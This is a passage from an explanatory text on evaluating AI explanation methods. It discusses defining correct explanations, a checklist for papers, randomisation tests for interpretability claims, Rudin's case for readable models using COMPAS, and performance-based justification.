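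Next, they should check whether they need an explanation at all. Chen and colleagues note that in one earlier study of people working with an AI, showing the model's confidence was competitive with giving explanations. In the racket example, the data scientist could measure how often the network recognises a racket lying on a bench.

If simpler checks are not enough, the team tests the heatmaps on cases with known answers. It trains some networks on pictures where people and rackets appear together and others on pictures where they don't, then confirms which networks rely on people. It then measures whether the heatmaps for those networks put more weight on the person. Finally, it gives the heatmaps to data scientists and counts how often they identify the faulty networks.

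Chen and colleagues describe this procedure but report no results for it. Adebayo and colleagues used a similar design in their planted-fault experiments, with mixed results. By this standard, heatmaps would not yet be an established test for blurred-background shortcuts.

The medical analogy also shows that the two uses can overlap. Doctors set a broken leg on the basis of an X-ray alone because they know that X-rays are rarely wrong about such fractures. An explanation method could likewise justify decisions about a particular question if researchers measured its error rate on that question and found it low enough. Most current explanations cannot justify decisions because nobody has measured their error rates for the decisions in question.

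Chen and colleagues also warn against using a method's output to answer a question it was not designed for. Their example is treating SHAP scores as slopes, which would show how the output changes with each feature. Their warning would rule out using Maria's score for debts to predict what would happen if she paid some off.

### Defining a correct explanation first

Nobody can measure how often an explanation is wrong without first defining what would make it right. Haufe and colleagues complain that researchers usually start with an algorithm and then look for purposes it might serve. They would reverse the order:

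1. Find out what the users need to know.
2. Turn that into a formal problem with a definition of a correct answer.
3. Design a method to solve the problem.
4. Analyse mathematically whether the method meets the definition.
5. Test it on data for which the correct answers are known.
6. Improve other qualities, such as robustness.

Researchers have already built suitable datasets for the fifth step. In one, they added artificial lesions to brain scans, so they knew exactly which pixels were relevant.

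Haufe and colleagues suggest that, at a minimum, a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the target y that the model is trained to predict. In symbols, p(y | x_j) must differ from p(y) for some values of the feature x_j. LIME and SHAP fail this requirement whenever they give a suppressor a nonzero score.

But the requirement would not have ruled out several of the worst faults. The source tag was strongly associated with horses in the photographs, and asthma was associated with a lower risk of death in the pneumonia data. A feature can therefore meet the definition and still be a bad basis for a decision. The requirement is also unsuitable for a developer who wants to know whether a model uses age at all, even as a suppressor. Haufe and colleagues accept that different users need different definitions, so these problems are a reason to choose the definition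 carefully, not to do without one.

They also argue that a successful user study cannot replace a definition. An incorrect explanation might still help doctors make better decisions. People can also adjust their judgement to fit wrong explanations they have seen, and the explanations will then seem to agree with expert opinion.

### A checklist for papers

Moshkovitz and colleagues turn similar concerns into a checklist for research papers. The last column of this table applies that checklist to cases from earlier sections.

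| Requirement | A typical failure | An earlier case that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| A clear definition of the goal | The goal is circular or undefined | LIME, whose inventors did not define which features would be correct |
| Claims that an experiment could refute | The paper assumes the claim without evidence | The many papers that ran SHAP and called a model explainable without evaluating the scores |
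| A test of faithfulness suited to the goal | The picture serves as its own validation | Heatmaps that researchers accepted because they covered the diseased area |
| A concrete use | A vague benefit, such as "helps trust" | *CheXNet*'s maps, which were meant "to interpret the network predictions" |
| Evaluation with users in the intended setting | Only automatic measures | Auto-interpretability scores for sparse autoencoders |

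Moshkovitz and colleagues say that perhaps no single paper meets all five requirements, but that earlier work has met each of them. They cite counterfactual explanations as having a clear goal, which is to find the smallest feasible change to an input that would change the prediction. Anyone with access to the model can check such an explanation by running the model on the changed input. For an experiment that could refute a claim, they cite the randomisation test for saliency maps.

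They consider the objection that many existing methods are so misleading that researchers should discard them instead of trying to develop foundations for them. They reply that foundations need not mean proving theorems about existing methods, since researchers can also set goals and tests for methods that nobody has invented yet. Their criticism applies to methods that claim to help particular users, and they exempt research into the inner workings of models when its main aim is scientific understanding.

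The checklist exposes vagueness well but would be less effective against dishonesty. A bank that used LaundryML could state its goal precisely, report that its rule list agrees with 98 per cent of the model's decisions and show that applicants understand the rules. The list could still hide discrimination in the remaining 2 per cent. A regulator would have to ask whether average agreement across applicants is the right test of faithfulness, and would need some idea of what the bank might be hiding to do so.

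### What a dead salmon can teach

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. In a standard analysis, parts of its brain appeared to predict the emotional content of the photographs. The analysis had tested many points in the scan without correcting for chance findings.

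The paper argues that explanation methods have a similar problem and recommends a randomised control as a routine test. Researchers apply their method to the real network and to B copies with random weights, and give each result a score for how well the explanation fits. They then calculate

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the real network) / (B + 1).

A small p means that random networks rarely do as well as the real one. If 20 copies all score lower than the real network, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The test therefore does not require many copies.

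The paper demonstrates the test on BERT, an older language model, using linear probes to predict from each layer's activations whether a film review is positive. The probes beat random guessing by a wide margin on every layer, but they did not do significantly better on any layer than probes on 100 randomised copies of the model. For identifying parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only probes on the trained model's middle layers did significantly better than those on the randomised copies. Much of this information is already in the words, and random layers can pass it on without having learned anything.

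Some findings still hold after the test, but in a weaker form. When probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small Pythia model, the numbers that represent the words before the first layer already explained about 45 per cent of the variation. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones, so the model had learned something about geography there, but a comparison with guessing would have greatly overstated how much.

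Even a statistically significant explanation may not be the only one that fits. The paper describes a tiny network that we can adapt to Maria's bank. Two units, A and B, both switch on when an applicant's debts are high, and the network refuses the applicant when at least one is on. A researcher who disables B sees the same decisions as before and may conclude that A causes the refusals, while a colleague who disables A will credit B. Choosing the simpler explanation doesn't help, because both involve a single unit.

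They could settle the question by forcing one unit on for an applicant with low debts. The network will refuse the applicant whichever unit they choose, and only an explanation that includes both units predicts this. Statisticians call a problem *identifiable* if the available evidence singles out one answer. When the evidence fits several explanations, the paper recommends reporting all of them, along with how much the results vary between data samples and training runs.

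These standards would have ruled out Guided Backpropagation's maps of ordinary photographs as explanations of what a network had learned. They would also have required anyone citing a high auto-interpretability score to compare it with a random model's score. They would not have detected the suppressor problem, because randomising the weights does change SHAP's scores.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, in which researchers look for hypotheses and have not yet tested them. This fits the distinction between using an explanation to debug a model and using one to justify a decision.

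### Rudin's case for readable models

These standards are for explaining models that people cannot read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that we should try much harder to avoid using such models for high-stakes decisions.

Her main example is COMPAS, the program that predicts reoffending. It uses more than 130 factors, and its owner keeps the formula secret. On data from one Florida county, a list of three rules had similar error rates. It predicts that a defendant will be arrested within two years in any of these cases:

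- the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20
- the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences
- the defendant has more than three prior offences.

Rudin concludes that readable models need not be less accurate than unreadable ones, at least for data with meaningful features, such as age or income. She says she has worked on many applications in healthcare, criminal justice and finance without finding a high-stakes one that required an unreadable model.

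A short rule list also gives clerks fewer chances to make mistakes. If they enter 1 per cent of answers incorrectly, the chance of at least one error among 130 answers is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73 per cent. And a judge can see at once that the three rules leave out the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS leaves it out too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

She is especially critical of explanations that come from a second model. She writes that an explanation that is right 90 per cent of the time is wrong 10 per cent of the time, so people can trust neither it nor the model it explains. This is convincing for the 10,000 refused applicants, of whom 1,000 would get a false reason, but less so for debugging, where a false lead may waste only half an hour. Rudin objects that developers would then have two models to troubleshoot. Yet she says that even a post hoc explanation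 would have exposed one network's reliance on the word "portable" on X-rays. The planted-fault experiments suggest that this is too optimistic.

A misleading explanation can also serve as evidence against a system and unfairly damage its reputation. According to Rudin, the news organisation ProPublica fitted its own model to COMPAS's scores, found that race mattered in that model and accused COMPAS of depending on race. She thinks COMPAS may not use race at all, except through race's connection with age and criminal history. Whether COMPAS treats groups unequally is a separate question, which people can investigate by comparing its error rates across groups.

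Rudin considers two possible policies for high-stakes decisions. The stricter one would prohibit an unreadable model if a readable one performed equally well, which would have excluded COMPAS on the Florida data. The weaker one would make organisations that introduce an unreadable model report how accurate the readable alternatives are, so COMPAS's sellers would have had to disclose that a model made of three rules did about as well on the same data.

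She acknowledges several costs. Companies would find it hard to charge for a formula that fits on an index card, and she accepts that if the stricter rule applied too broadly, it could discourage them from developing useful systems. Readable models also take more expertise and computing effort to build. The program behind the three rules minimises

(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules).

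If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worthwhile only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list would take far too long, so the programmers found mathematical shortcuts that cut the time for the Florida data to under a minute. Rudin argues that in high-stakes settings this effort costs less than a flawed model.

A more serious limit is that some tasks have no known readable model. Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, prefer interpretable models where feasible, but say that post hoc methods are often the only tools available for language models and many other modern systems. Rudin's two rules would therefore have had little effect on the cases involving sparse autoencoders or written reasoning.

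A readable rule can still be wrong. A 19-year-old man can check that the list was applied to him correctly, but he may still object that it predicts his arrest from his age and sex alone. Knowing that the list performs as well as COMPAS will not reassure him if COMPAS performs badly. Suppressors can also mislead people who read a simple model, although Haufe and colleagues accept that these readers have less to investigate when there are fewer features.

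### Testing performance instead

Another way to justify a system is to measure how well it works instead of explaining it, as Ghassemi and colleagues recommend for hospitals. This standard would have revealed the problem with the COVID-19 networks. It would also have led employers to look beyond HireVue's explainability statement for evidence about job performance.

But it would probably have passed the pneumonia model with the asthma rule, because that model accurately predicted deaths under the usual care. Performance tests can justify a decision only if they measure the outcome of that decision.

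We often trust people without knowing exactly how they reach their conclusions. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, gives the example of a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease. She can point to plaques on the scan, describe her training and cite her record of accurate diagnoses, but neither she nor anyone else can be sure that only the plaques influenced her. Peters thinks it would be unreasonable to demand more transparency from AI used in science than from scientists.

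He thinks reliability is not enough without sufficiently faithful explanations. He believes post hoc explanations can count as justification if developers cross-check them in several ways. One check he suggests is whether LIME and SHAP agree, but this is weak evidence because the two can share a fault. Another is to change the feature and run the model again, which is better evidence because it tests the model directly.

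Colleagues seem to accept the neuroradiologist's conclusion mainly because of her record. If she pointed to the same plaques but her diagnoses were usually wrong, few would accept it. This supports the people who put performance first, at least when deciding whether to rely in general on an expert or a system.

Performance figures are averages, so they don't show whether a particular decision was right. Suppose the bank's model refuses 5 per cent of the applicants who would have repaid their loans. The bank may have good grounds for using it, but an applicant in that 5 per cent still needs to know what went wrong. If the bank's records wrongly showed that Maria had moved house, an accurate reason for the refusal would let her correct the mistake. The bank could confirm that the mistake had affected the decision by fixing the entry and running the model again.
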